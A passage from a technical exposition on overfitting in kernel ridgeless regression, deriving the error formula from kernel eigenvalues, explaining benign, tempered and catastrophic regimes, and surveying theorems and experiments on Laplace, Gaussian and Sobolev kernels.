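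Their example is the parity function, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of ones among d bits is even or odd. If d is odd and the kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, parity has the lowest learnability in a group of 2^(d−1) orthogonal functions. Its learnability is therefore at most n/2^(d−1), and its test error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With 21 bits, reducing the error to a quarter of what predicting zero would give takes at least 524,288 examples, which is a quarter of all possible inputs.

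### Deriving the formula for Gaussian inputs

The derivation reuses the notation from the proof of Bartlett and colleagues' theorem: zᵢ lists the training inputs' rescaled coordinates in direction i, A = XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, and Bᵢ is A without direction i. For now, define κ by

1/κ = tr(A⁻¹)

In a large problem, this trace hardly varies between samples and hardly changes when one direction is removed. Because zᵢ is Gaussian and independent of Bᵢ, the number zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ is close to tr(Bᵢ⁻¹), and therefore to 1/κ.

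Suppose the true function lies in direction i and the labels are noiseless. The interpolator recovers the fraction λᵢzᵢᵀA⁻¹zᵢ of its coefficient. By the Sherman–Morrison formula,

λᵢzᵢᵀA⁻¹zᵢ = λᵢzᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ / (1 + λᵢzᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ) ≈ (λᵢ/κ) / (1 + λᵢ/κ) = Lᵢ

The left side, summed over all directions, is exactly tr(A⁻¹A) = n. The learnabilities therefore add up to n, so this κ is the one defined earlier.

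For the noise part, repeat the step with A⁻² and write s for tr(A⁻²):

zᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ ≈ s(1 − Lᵢ)²

Multiply both sides by λᵢ and sum. The left side becomes tr(A⁻²A) = tr(A⁻¹) = 1/κ. Since λᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) = κLᵢ, the right side becomes sκ Σᵢ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), so

sκ² = 1/Σᵢ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) = 1/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

Now multiply by λᵢ² instead and sum again. The left side is the trace that gave the noise part in the earlier proof, and the right side is sκ² Σᵢ Lᵢ². The noise part of the excess risk is therefore

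σ² Σᵢ Lᵢ² / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

Adding the noise in the test label itself gives E_0σ².

The error from the signal is multiplied by the same factor. If the true function is vⱼφⱼ, the fitted coefficient falls short by (1 − Lⱼ)vⱼ. The model must still fit the training labels, and since A⁻¹zⱼ ≈ (1 − Lⱼ)Bⱼ⁻¹zⱼ, it uses the other directions to fit this remainder just as it would fit independent noise of variance (1 − Lⱼ)²vⱼ². The shortfall and the resulting errors in the other directions together add E_0(1 − Lⱼ)²vⱼ² to the test error.

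### From physics to proof

Simon and colleagues trace the formula to Sollich's 2001 work on Gaussian process regression, which is closely related to kernel regression. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived it again in 2020 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data. Removing one direction at a time resembles the cavity method, another technique from physics. Statisticians had meanwhile found equivalent results for linear regression using random matrix theory. Mallinar and colleagues used the formula as the starting point for their three regimes.

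For kernels, the simple derivations assume that the test error is the same as if the eigenfunctions were independent Gaussian variables (the Gaussian-feature assumption). A kernel's eigenfunctions aren't independent, but the derivation used little more than the fact that zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ is close to a trace, so weaker conditions could be enough.

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, gave error bounds that hold even in infinitely many dimensions. For suitable ridge penalties, the relative error is roughly 1/n for the noise part and 1/√n for the signal part. A relative bound is important for benign overfitting because the excess risk goes to zero, so a fixed additive error would eventually exceed it. They assume that the eigenvalues have a finite sum, and that either the rescaled coordinates are independent with light tails or convex functions of them stay close to their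 averages. The true function must also be very smooth, with Σᵢ θ*ᵢ²/λᵢ finite, though they suspect that only their proof needs this. Their theorem for interpolation also requires that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the sample covariance isn't too close to zero.

Most non-linear kernels violate those conditions. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) relaxed them in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* and allowed any true function with finite variance. They split the directions into a head and a tail at an index m, which may exceed n. Quadratic expressions in the head coordinates must stay reasonably close to their means, and the tail's part of the kernel matrix must be close to a multiple of the identity. The second condition typically requires r_m to be much larger than n.

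They verified these conditions for inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional sphere and kernels that depend on the inner product. If ℓ is the integer closest to log n/log d, the relative error is at most about

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1))

up to logarithmic factors. This is never much worse than d^(−1/4), but that is still 0.45 for d = 24, where their simulations matched the formula closely for sample sizes from 2 to 20,000. The formula is evidently better than the proofs can yet guarantee. Their general bound is also weak for ridgeless regression when the tail sum is small, because it divides by the sixth power of that sum. Nor can any theorem cover all kernels, since for some the test error keeps varying from sample to sample however large n is.

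### Tests on real data

Misiakiewicz and Saeed also tried ridgeless regression on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 9. They estimated the eigenvalues and the coefficients vᵢ from 25,000 images and predicted the test error for training sets of up to 20,000. The predictions followed the measured errors for all three kernels, including the neural tangent kernel of a five-layer network. Simon and colleagues found similar agreement on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. These labels contain little noise, but the experiments still test E_0 because it also multiplies the signal's error.

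The formula also predicts that if the true function lies in a direction with λᵢ < Σⱼλⱼ²/(2Σⱼλⱼ), the first few examples raise the test error above its value with no data. Simon and colleagues confirmed this in experiments.

In practice, these predictions require eigenvalues computed from a sample larger than the training set. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, calculate them from the covariance of the raw inputs instead. For a kernel that doesn't change when all inputs are rotated together, they approximate the eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials (the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data) in the inputs' principal coordinates. The eigenvalue of a degree-ℓ polynomial is a kernel-dependent constant c_ℓ times the variances of the coordinates in its leading term. For example, the product of the first two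 coordinates has eigenvalue c₂ times the product of their variances.

Karkada and colleagues used these eigenvalues and a polynomial decomposition of the labels to predict test errors on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They proved the approximation only for Gaussian inputs, in two limiting cases. It fails when the kernel is too narrow and, for the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, when a few directions dominate the inputs. It is also less accurate on MNIST and tabular data than on complex photographs, whose principal coordinates look more Gaussian.

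There is a way to avoid the eigenvalues altogether. Generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s, estimates the test error from the training data alone. In the ridgeless case the estimate is

n‖**K**⁻¹**y**‖² / tr(**K**⁻¹)²

where **K** is the kernel matrix. In the derivation above, tr(**K**⁻¹) was 1/κ, and for pure-noise labels the estimate reduces to E_0σ². Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that, under conditions like those for the formula, its ratio to the true test error tends to 1, even with no penalty. An interpolator's training error is zero whatever its test error, yet the training data still contain enough information to estimate the latter.

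### The link to effective ranks

The formula agrees with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. With κ in place of γ/n, the rough calculation from its proof gives ΣLᵢ²/n ≈ k/n + n/R_k, where k is the number of eigenvalues that are at least κ. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, make this precise for k ≤ n/2:

¼(k/n + n/(4R_k)) ≤ ΣLᵢ²/n ≤ k/n + 4n/R_k

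In their 2023 paper on the cost of overfitting, Zhou and colleagues prove a sharper upper bound. For any k below n with R_k > n,

E_0 ≤ (1 − k/n)⁻² · (1 − n/R_k)⁻¹

With k = 5, the running example gives 1.12, while the actual E_0 is 1.06. They also show that E_0 tends to 1 exactly when k/n and n/R_k tend to 0 for the smallest k with k + r_k ≥ n. This is the earlier condition without the unspecified constant in the threshold.

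E_0 is also an upper limit on the cost of overfitting, which is the ridgeless model's test error divided by that of the best ridge model. A positive penalty raises κ and lowers every Lᵢ, so it can only increase the bracket in the error formula. Since the factor in front of the bracket is also never below 1, no ridge model can have a test error below the ridgeless one divided by E_0. The limit is reached when the labels are pure noise, because the best ridge model then predicts zero. The argument covers only penalties of zero or more, and a negative penalty can do better in some problems.

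### What happens when the spectrum changes

In practice the covariance is an estimate, or it changes when someone adds features or retrains a model. Imanov and colleagues ask which changes can turn benign overfitting into harmful overfitting. They study ΣLᵢ²/n, which determines the noise part of the test error.

If one eigenvalue λⱼ increases by a small percentage, ΣLᵢ²/n changes by at most that percentage times

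(2/n) · min(λⱼ/κ, κ/λⱼ)

Only eigenvalues near κ therefore have much effect. An eigenvalue a thousand times larger or smaller has almost none, because the model fits directions with very large eigenvalues nearly completely and ignores those with very small ones individually.

Adding a matrix of rank k to the covariance therefore changes ΣLᵢ²/n by at most 3k/n, however large the matrix's entries, because at most k eigenvalues can cross any given level. In a simulation with n = 200 and 4,000 equal eigenvalues, Imanov and colleagues multiplied k of them, for k up to 80, by as much as a million, and ΣLᵢ²/n rose by only about k/n.

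A change that looks tiny can do more damage. With one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n², the noise part is of order σ²/n and κ is about 1/n. If n of the small eigenvalues are raised to 1/n, then as n grows, the change vanishes relative to the largest eigenvalue and affects a vanishing fraction of the directions. It still does damage because the raised eigenvalues are close to κ.

The budget shows what happens. Write the new κ as K/n. The n raised directions take n/(1 + K) units in total and the remaining small ones take about n/K, so

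1/(1 + K) + 1/K = 1

The solution is the golden ratio, K ≈ 1.618. Each raised direction has learnability 0.382, so ΣLᵢ²/n tends to 0.382² ≈ 0.146. The noise part tends to 0.146σ²/0.854 ≈ 0.171σ² instead of zero, so overfitting is no longer benign.

A covariance estimate can therefore be accurate by the usual matrix norms and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether overfitting is benign. A better test is to count the eigenvalues that cross the region around κ and compare that count with n rather than with the dimension. If the count is negligible relative to n, the noise part stays benign.

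These theorems describe the formula, so they apply to a real model only if the formula does. Imanov and colleagues checked this with 3,000 random features of small digit images and n = 300. Multiplying the variances of 300 weak directions by 1,000 raised ΣLᵢ²/n from 0.53 to 0.73, and simulations matched the formula. When they multiplied the variances of the 20 strongest directions by 1,000, the formula predicted no change, but the simulated noise part rose to about 3.4σ², three times the predicted 1.1σ². The increase came from dependence between the strong and weak coordinates, so no formula based only on the spectrum could have predicted it.

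### Merging two sets of inputs

Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, study the effect of adding a whole new group of features. They compare minimum-norm interpolation on each of two Gaussian inputs with interpolation on both together, for the same labels. They give effective-rank conditions on the full spectrum that are sufficient, but not necessary, for benign overfitting in regression. If each input's covariance satisfies these conditions, so does the joint covariance, however the two inputs are correlated. When the conditions do not hold, combining the inputs can make overfitting harmful, and Liu and Xia construct an example in which overfitting is benign on each input alone but harmful on both together.

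The error formula shows one way this can happen. Suppose we add a second input to the running example, with 10,000 independent directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to the labels. On its own, this input does no harm, because the best prediction from it is zero and the interpolator stays close to zero. With both inputs, κ rises from 0.0104 to about 99. The learnability of each signal direction falls from 99% to 1%, so the interpolator loses nearly all the signal.

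The harm comes from the second input's scale. Dividing that input by 100 would reduce its variances to 0.0001, and the model would again recover about 98% of each signal coefficient. The noise part doesn't cause the harm, because merging independent inputs can only raise κ. Every direction's learnability therefore falls or stays the same, and ΣLᵢ²/n can't exceed the sum of its values for the separate inputs.

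For classification, Liu and Xia fit the same kind of interpolator to labels of ±1 and find no comparable protection. Shrinking a prediction doesn't change its sign, so what matters is how much of the signal survives relative to the error from the other directions. Merging can make two benign inputs harmful or two harmful ones benign. In one of their constructions, merging two inputs makes classification benign while regression on the same inputs stays harmful.

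## When is overfitting tempered?

Overfitting is tempered when E_0, the factor by which ridgeless regression multiplies label noise, tends to a finite value above 1 as the sample grows. For a fixed kernel and data distribution, the standard case is a power-law spectrum, λᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, for which E_0 tends to α. Overfitting is benign if the eigenvalues decay more slowly than every such power law, and catastrophic if they decay faster than every one.

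### The kernel theorem

Mallinar and colleagues let n grow in the error formula of the previous section while the kernel and the data distribution stay fixed. They allow a ridge penalty δ, which adds δ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and changes the equation for κ to

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

For any noise variance σ² > 0, they prove that the test error tends to

- σ² if δ > 0, or if δ = 0 and λᵢ = i⁻¹ ln^(−a) i with a > 1 (benign);
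- ασ² if δ = 0 and λᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1 (tempered);
- infinity if δ = 0 and the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−ln i), in the sense that each ratio λᵢ/λᵢ₊₁ is at least as large as for that sequence (catastrophic).

The excess risk in the tempered case is therefore (α − 1)σ². A slower decay than i^(−ln i), such as i^(−ln ln i), would also work, according to the paper.

The theorem assumes that infinitely many eigenvalues are positive and their sum is finite. It also assumes the true function has finite variance, with none in directions whose eigenvalue is zero. Under these assumptions κ goes to zero, so the model eventually learns every direction that contains part of the signal. Only the noise term E_0σ² remains, so the three cases differ only in the limit of E_0.

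A fixed ridge penalty δ gives benign fitting because it keeps κ at or above δ/n. Decreasing eigenvalues with a finite sum must fall faster than 1/i, so the number of eigenvalues above δ/n is a vanishing fraction of n. The model then fits few directions closely enough to pick up their noise. This requires the penalty to stay fixed as n grows. Some papers instead add nδ to the diagonal, which distorts the fitted function however large n is.

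A model with a ridge penalty δ doesn't interpolate, but Mallinar and colleagues point out that it becomes an interpolator if δ is instead added to the kernel K(x, x′) only when x and x′ are the same point. This changes the kernel matrix exactly as the ridge does and gives the same predictions at new inputs, much like the extra coordinates that turned ridge regression into interpolation earlier. The fitted function has an infinitely narrow spike at each training point, where it passes through the noisy label.

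### Where the factor α comes from

With λᵢ = i^(−α) and no ridge, the learnability of direction i is 1/(1 + κi^α). These terms decrease with i, so replacing their sum by an integral changes it by at most 1, which is negligible compared with n. Substituting u = κ^(1/α)·i gives

n = Σᵢ Lᵢ ≈ κ^(−1/α) · I₁, with I₁ = ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^α)

Σᵢ Lᵢ² ≈ κ^(−1/α) · I₂, with I₂ = ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^α)²

Now integrate I₁ by parts. The boundary term u/(1 + u^α) is zero at both ends because α > 1, which leaves

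I₁ = ∫₀^∞ αu^α/(1 + u^α)² du = α(I₁ − I₂)

where the last step writes u^α as (1 + u^α) − 1. Hence I₂ = (1 − 1/α)I₁, so ΣLᵢ² ≈ (1 − 1/α)n and

E_0 = n/(n − (1 − 1/α)n) = α

Mallinar and colleagues evaluate both integrals explicitly and call the simple answer "a pleasant surprise". They suspect a shorter proof exists, and integration by parts gives one.

There is also a way to see the result without integrals. When ln κ rises, Lᵢ falls at the rate Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ). Since the learnabilities add up to n, summing these rates gives n − ΣLᵢ² = −dn/d(ln κ), and therefore, for any spectrum,

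E_0 = −d(ln κ)/d(ln n)

So E_0 is how steeply κ falls as n grows on a log-log plot. For a power-law spectrum, κ is proportional to n^(−α), so E_0 is α. With a wide, flat tail of total variance γ, κ is about γ/n, so E_0 is 1 and overfitting is benign. For λᵢ = e^(−i), κ is roughly e^(−n), so E_0 is n and the test error on pure noise is about nσ².

A power-law spectrum has the same shape around κ at every sample size, apart from scale. With α = 2, for example, about 1.7 directions per training example have a learnability between 0.1 and 0.9. More data moves this band further down the spectrum without changing its share of the total learnability. Imanov and colleagues distinguish the three regimes by the ratio ΣLᵢ²/n, which tends to 0 in the benign case, 1 in the catastrophic case, and 1 − 1/α for a power law.

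The theorem describes the error formula, so it applies to a regression only where the formula does. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) prove the tempered and catastrophic cases without the formula. They assume that the number of directions is finite and at least a large multiple of n, and that the coordinates are independent and light-tailed. With high probability, the excess risk then stays between two positive constants for power-law decay and grows at least in proportion to n for exponential decay. They don't recover the factor α.

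### Laplace and Gaussian kernels

For data on a d-dimensional surface, the i-th eigenvalue of the Laplace kernel falls as i^(−(d+1)/d). That makes α = 1 + 1/d, so the predicted excess risk is σ²/d, which is half the noise variance in two dimensions and a tenth in ten. On a sphere, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks decay at the same rate, so the predicted excess risk is also σ²/d. For comparison, copying the label of the nearest training input gives an excess risk of σ² in any dimension.

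The formula's constant isn't exact for the real kernel. In one dimension the formula predicts an excess of σ², but the Laplace interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, which give an excess of (2/3)σ².

The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall roughly as e^(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power law, so the theorem predicts catastrophic overfitting. Tangent kernels of networks with other activations can be tempered or catastrophic, because a suitable activation function can produce almost any kernel on the sphere, including the Gaussian one. Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel in a finite dimension whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough for benign overfitting, and they leave finding one as an open problem.

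They tested the factor α on synthetic data with 10,000 independent Gaussian features, the i-th with variance exactly i^(−α). The signal had variance 10 and the label noise variance 1, and they measured the error on 3,000 test points. As n grew, the test error approached α, and at n = 1,024 it was already close to α for a range of exponents. This confirms the limit but doesn't test the Gaussian-feature assumption, since the features were generated as Gaussian.

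A second set of experiments used actual kernels, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and labels that were pure noise of variance 1. The correct prediction was therefore zero everywhere. They ran each setting 100 times and plotted the median error against noiseless test labels:

| Kernel | Ridge penalty | Error as n grew |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.1 | fell towards zero |
| Laplace | none | levelled off above zero |
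| Gaussian | none | eventually rose without levelling off |

In a separate experiment on spheres of different dimensions d, the Laplace kernel's excess risk fell roughly as 1/d. Mallinar and colleagues could not tell whether it approached 1/d or a smaller multiple of 1/d.

Catastrophic overfitting can take many training examples to appear. In higher dimensions, the ridgeless Gaussian kernel had a lower error at a given sample size n, and the error began to diverge at a larger n. On a sphere in about a thousand dimensions, the error had still not diverged with a million examples. Overfitting also looked tempered on MNIST, which has only 60,000 training images.

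### A test for any fixed spectrum

Power laws are a special family, and Mallinar and colleagues left open whether every slower decay is benign and every faster one catastrophic. In their 2023 paper on the cost of overfitting, Zhou and colleagues settle this with a criterion based on the effective rank r_k. For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many positive eigenvalues, they consider the limit, as k grows, of

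k/r_k = kλₖ₊₁ / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ

If the limit is zero, E_0 tends to 1. If it is positive and finite, E_0 stays bounded but above 1, and if it is infinite, E_0 goes to infinity. The ratio compares k times the variance of the tail's first direction with the total variance of the tail. When the ratio is small, the tail's total variance is much larger than k times that of its first direction, which is enough to spread the noise thinly.

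| Eigenvalues | r_k for large k | Limit of k/r_k | Limit of E_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i⁻¹ ln^(−a) i, a > 1 | k ln k/(a − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | k/(α − 1) | α − 1 | α |
| e^(−i) | 1.58 | infinite | infinite |

For the power law, E_0 tends to exactly one plus the limit of k/r_k.

The benign half of the proof uses the bound from the previous section,

E_0 ≤ (1 − k/n)⁻² · (1 − n/R_k)⁻¹

which follows from two applications of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Write γ for the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th. The first k learnabilities are at most 1 each, so the others add up to at least n − k. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

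(n − k)² ≤ (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)²) · γ

The sum in brackets, multiplied by κ, is at most ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), which equals n/E_0, so 1/E_0 ≥ κ(n − k)²/(nγ). A similar step shows that κ ≥ (1 − n/R_k)γ/n, and combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

To apply it, let k be a small fraction ε of n. Since R_k is at least r_k, n/R_k is at most (k/r_k)/ε, which goes to zero if k/r_k does. The limit of E_0 is then at most (1 − ε)⁻², and ε can be as small as we like. For the catastrophic half, Zhou and colleagues prove that for any k ≥ n

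ΣLᵢ²/n ≥ (n/k) · ((k − n)/(k − n + r_k))²

If r_k is much smaller than k, taking k slightly above n makes the right side close to 1, so E_0 grows without limit.

The upper bound is much less useful when overfitting is tempered. For λᵢ = i^(−2), the best choice is k = n/2, which gives E_0 ≤ 12, although the true limit is 2. For α above about 3.4, the result gives no bound for large n, because no k below n has R_k > n. Zhou and colleagues therefore prove another bound for this regime. It is roughly a constant times 1 + k/r_k over a finite range of k around n.

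The ratio also explains why the Gaussian kernel diverges slowly. If its eigenvalues were exactly e^(−i^(2/d)) with d = 10, k/r_k would be about 0.25 at k = 1,000, 2.4 at a million and 12 at a billion. The ratio tends to infinity as k grows, but with any realistic amount of data the kernel would behave like a tempered one.

Some spectra fit none of the three cases because k/r_k has no limit. Suppose the eigenvalues come in blocks, where the m-th block has total variance 2^(−m) divided equally among its directions, and each block has vastly more directions than the one before. E_0 is close to 1 when n is much larger than one block and much smaller than the next, but about 1.21 when n is twice the size of a block, so it keeps oscillating as n grows. Mallinar and colleagues regard methods without a limiting error as pathological, though the oscillation in this case is small.

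### Harmful compared with what?

So far the benchmark has been the best possible predictor. Zhou and colleagues object that this mixes the harm from fitting noise with the difficulty of the problem, so their cost of overfitting uses the best ridge model instead.

By the same argument, E_0 also limits how much the test error can rise for any penalty between zero and the best one. In the running example, E_0 is 1.06, so choosing too small a penalty can raise the test error by at most 6%.

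There is a lower limit too. The ridgeless test error is at least E_0σ², so

E_0 · σ²/(test error of the best ridge model) ≤ cost ≤ E_0

Under the assumptions of the kernel theorem, the best ridge model's error tends to σ², so the cost of overfitting tends to E_0 and the two benchmarks agree in the limit. If the best ridge model's error stays above σ², perhaps because the kernel cannot represent the true function, the cost still tends to 1 whenever E_0 does, and if there is some label noise, it still goes to infinity whenever E_0 does. When E_0 is tempered, the cost may be anything from 1 up to E_0, so E_0 alone does not determine whether overfitting is benign or tempered by this measure.

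The benchmarks can disagree strongly at a finite sample size. Take λᵢ = i^(−1.5), a true function with squared coefficients vᵢ² = i^(−2), and noise variance σ² = 0.001. The large-n form of the error formula gives these values:

| Examples | Ridgeless test error | Best ridge test error | Cost of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4σ² | 4.4σ² | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.79σ² | 1.66σ² | 1.08 |
| 100,000 | 1.53σ² | 1.17σ² | 1.30 |
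| 1,000,000 | 1.50σ² | 1.05σ² | 1.43 |

As n grows, the ridgeless model gets closer to the best possible predictor, but interpolation does more harm relative to using a penalty. With 1,000 examples, most of the error comes from parts of the signal that the model hasn't learned, and a penalty would only make it learn less. With a million, noise causes most of the excess error, and a penalty removes most of that excess. Comparing the error with and without a penalty is the better way to decide whether to regularise, while the excess risk is a better measure of how good the predictions are.

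Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, work out when a power-law problem is in the situation of the top row. For λᵢ = i^(−α) and vᵢ² = i^(−β), they find that at large n the best non-negative penalty is essentially zero if and only if

σ² ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1)) · (ridgeless test error without noise)

The signal must therefore be concentrated enough in the leading directions that β exceeds α, and the noise must be small compared with the error from unlearned signal. In the example, the factor is 2/3 and the condition holds up to about 1,950 examples. With fixed noise, the condition eventually fails because the unlearned signal keeps shrinking, so Simon and colleagues let the noise shrink too. They call overfitting "obligatory" in this regime because any substantial ridge penalty makes the predictions worse. When the inequality is strict, a negative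 penalty would generally do better than no penalty.

They then ran kernel regression on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with the tangent kernel of a convolutional network, varying the penalty. On the original labels, test error was lowest with a penalty at or near zero. When they added label noise, it was lowest with a clearly positive penalty. The original labels evidently contain very little noise, so good results from interpolating them don't show that the kernel would overfit benignly on noisier data.

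## Do kernels in a fixed dimension overfit as the spectrum predicts?

The spectrum only partly predicts how kernels overfit in a fixed dimension. Theorems that drop the Gaussian-feature assumption confirm that many common kernels don't overfit benignly in this setting. But the error formula can give the wrong size for the error, and for smooth kernels it can even give the wrong regime. One reason is that random inputs sometimes land very close together, which has no counterpart in a model with independent Gaussian features.

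### A check in one dimension

For eigenvalues that fall as i^(−α), the formula predicts an excess risk of (α − 1)σ². The Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/w) in one dimension has α = 2, so the predicted excess risk is σ², but the true limit is (2/3)σ², the same as for straight-line interpolation.

Between two neighbouring training inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator solves f″ = f/w², so it depends only on the labels at the two ends. When the gap is much shorter than w, this solution is almost a straight line, whether or not the inputs are evenly spaced. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network also interpolates one-dimensional data almost linearly, so the same limit should hold for that kernel. The formula correctly predicts that overfitting is tempered, but it overstates the excess by half.

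The difference comes from dependence among the eigenfunctions. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced on a circle and the kernel is translation-invariant, meaning that it depends only on x − x′. The eigenfunctions are then waves, and the interpolator divides each coefficient among a wave and its aliases in proportion to their eigenvalues, as in the earlier signal-processing example. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, give an exact noise formula for grids of this kind. In one dimension it amounts to

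noise part = σ² · (average over alias groups of Σλⱼ²/(Σλⱼ)²)

where both sums run over one group. For eigenvalues 1/k², the average is exactly 2/3. With independent Gaussian features, the same eigenvalues give 1, because every direction then overlaps by chance with all the others and not just with its aliases.

The average in this formula cannot exceed 1. On an evenly spaced grid, the noise part of the Gaussian kernel therefore tends to σ², although the spectrum predicts catastrophic overfitting.

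Random inputs cause the opposite error. Cubic spline interpolation chooses the curve with the smallest average squared second derivative, which corresponds to α = 4. If two inputs lie a distance δ apart and their labels differ by about σ, the curve between them has a slope of about σ/δ. The curve can't turn sharply, so it overshoots by roughly σh/δ, where h is the typical gap. Among n random inputs, the smallest gap is typically about h/n, so the overshoot there is of order nσ. This overshoot affects about 1/n of the interval and adds about n²σ²/n = nσ² to the average squared error. The Laplace kernel avoids this problem because a straight line between two labels never overshoots.

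| Kernel in one dimension | Excess predicted by the formula | Evenly spaced inputs | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (α = 2) | σ² | 0.67σ² | 0.67σ² |
| Cubic spline (α = 4) | 3σ² | 0.87σ² | grows with n |
| Gaussian | grows with n | tends to σ² | grows with n |

### Kernels that cannot overfit benignly

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that the Laplace kernel interpolator is inconsistent in any fixed odd dimension. They assumed that the inputs are drawn from a density on the unit ball that stays between two positive constants, and that the labels are a smooth, non-zero function plus noise of ±1. With high probability, the interpolator's squared distance from the true function stays above a positive constant for every kernel width at once, so choosing the width after seeing the data doesn't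 make the interpolator consistent.

The one-dimensional case shows why no width works. The next table assumes evenly spaced inputs and a true function that hardly changes between neighbours.

| Gap between inputs, divided by w | Noise part | Signal variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.67σ² | 0% |
| 1 | 0.59σ² | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.33σ² | 19% |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 70% |

A wide kernel spreads each label's noise over the whole gap between neighbouring inputs, while a narrow one confines the noise to a small region around each input. But the narrow kernel confines the signal too, so the prediction falls to nearly zero between inputs. Rakhlin and Zhai treat these two cases separately in their proof, dividing them where the kernel width w is comparable with n^(−1/d), the typical distance between neighbours in d dimensions. They expected the result to hold in even dimensions too.

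Beaglehole and colleagues extended the inconsistency result to a broad class of translation-invariant kernels, including the Gaussian, for any non-zero true function and any choice of width. Their proof requires the inputs to lie on a regular grid. Interpolation is inconsistent there even though the lack of close pairs of inputs favours smooth kernels.

*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) covers random inputs in every dimension, but only for a limited range of smoothness. It considers kernels whose norm is a Sobolev norm of order s, which measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order s, where s can be fractional. The eigenvalues of such a kernel fall as i^(−2s/d), so α = 2s/d. The theorem requires d/2 < s < 3d/4, or α between 1 and 1.5, and holds for all widths below 1. The Laplace kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, which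 is in this range when d is at least 3.

Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels are inconsistent too, but explains that the proof can't extend to s ≥ d because the closest pair of inputs then dominates the norm of the interpolator, as in the spline example. For s < d, the norm depends on the average distance between neighbours. This is a limitation of the proof, and the spline calculation suggests that very smooth kernels behave worse.

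Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, cover any power law with α > 1, but reach a slightly weaker conclusion. For every ε > 0, the excess risk is at least a constant times σ²n^(−ε) once n is large enough. They assume that the kernel is reasonably smooth and that Σλᵢᵇφᵢ(x)² stays bounded over x for every b > 1/α, which limits how large the eigenfunctions can be together at any input. Sobolev kernels satisfy this boundedness condition, as do the tangent kernels of ReLU networks for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere.

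Li and colleagues' proof uses the fact that reducing a ridge penalty can only increase the noise part, so the interpolator's noise part is at least that of ridge regression with a tiny penalty. The ridge noise part is roughly σ²/n times the number of eigenvalues above the penalty level. They can justify this estimate when that number is n^(1−ε), but not when it is a fixed fraction of n. The theorem rules out any useful rate of improvement but, as they point out, doesn't prove inconsistency, because an error that fell like 1/ln n would satisfy it for every ε.

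Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, removes the smoothness assumption on the kernel and measures the error in stricter norms. These norms divide the squared error in direction i by λᵢ^γ, for γ between 0 and 1, which gives more weight to errors in rapidly varying directions. Under the same condition on the eigenfunctions, the squared error grows at least about as fast as σ²n^(γα) for any γ > 0. For ordinary squared error (γ = 0), Yang recovers only the n^(−ε) bound. Error in a stricter norm can grow even when ordinary squared error does not. In straight-line interpolation, for example, the curve changes by about σ over a distance of 1/n, so its squared slope is of order σ²n², while its squared error in height stays near (2/3)σ².

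### Each noisy point spoils a neighbourhood

These theorems concern the exact minimum-norm interpolator of a kernel. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* proves a similar result for every interpolator whose norm is within a constant factor g of the minimum. The norm adds up the sizes of all derivatives up to order k, each measured by the average of its p-th power. The result allows any p ≥ 1, though only p = 2 corresponds to a kernel. The smoothness k must satisfy d/p < k < 1.5d/p, which for p = 2 is Buchholz's range.

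The proof is geometric and has three steps.

1. **The smallest norm can't be too large.** Place a separate bump on each training input, as high as its label and narrow enough not to touch the others. The sum of these bumps interpolates the data. A bump of radius r contributes about r^(d−kp) to the p-th power of the norm. Most inputs are about n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour, so the n bumps together contribute about n^(kp/d). The minimum-norm interpolator can't exceed this. The upper limit on k ensures that a few close pairs don't dominate the sum.
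2. **Many noisy points are well separated.** A fixed fraction of the training inputs have labels that are clearly wrong and no neighbour closer than a constant times n^(−1/d).
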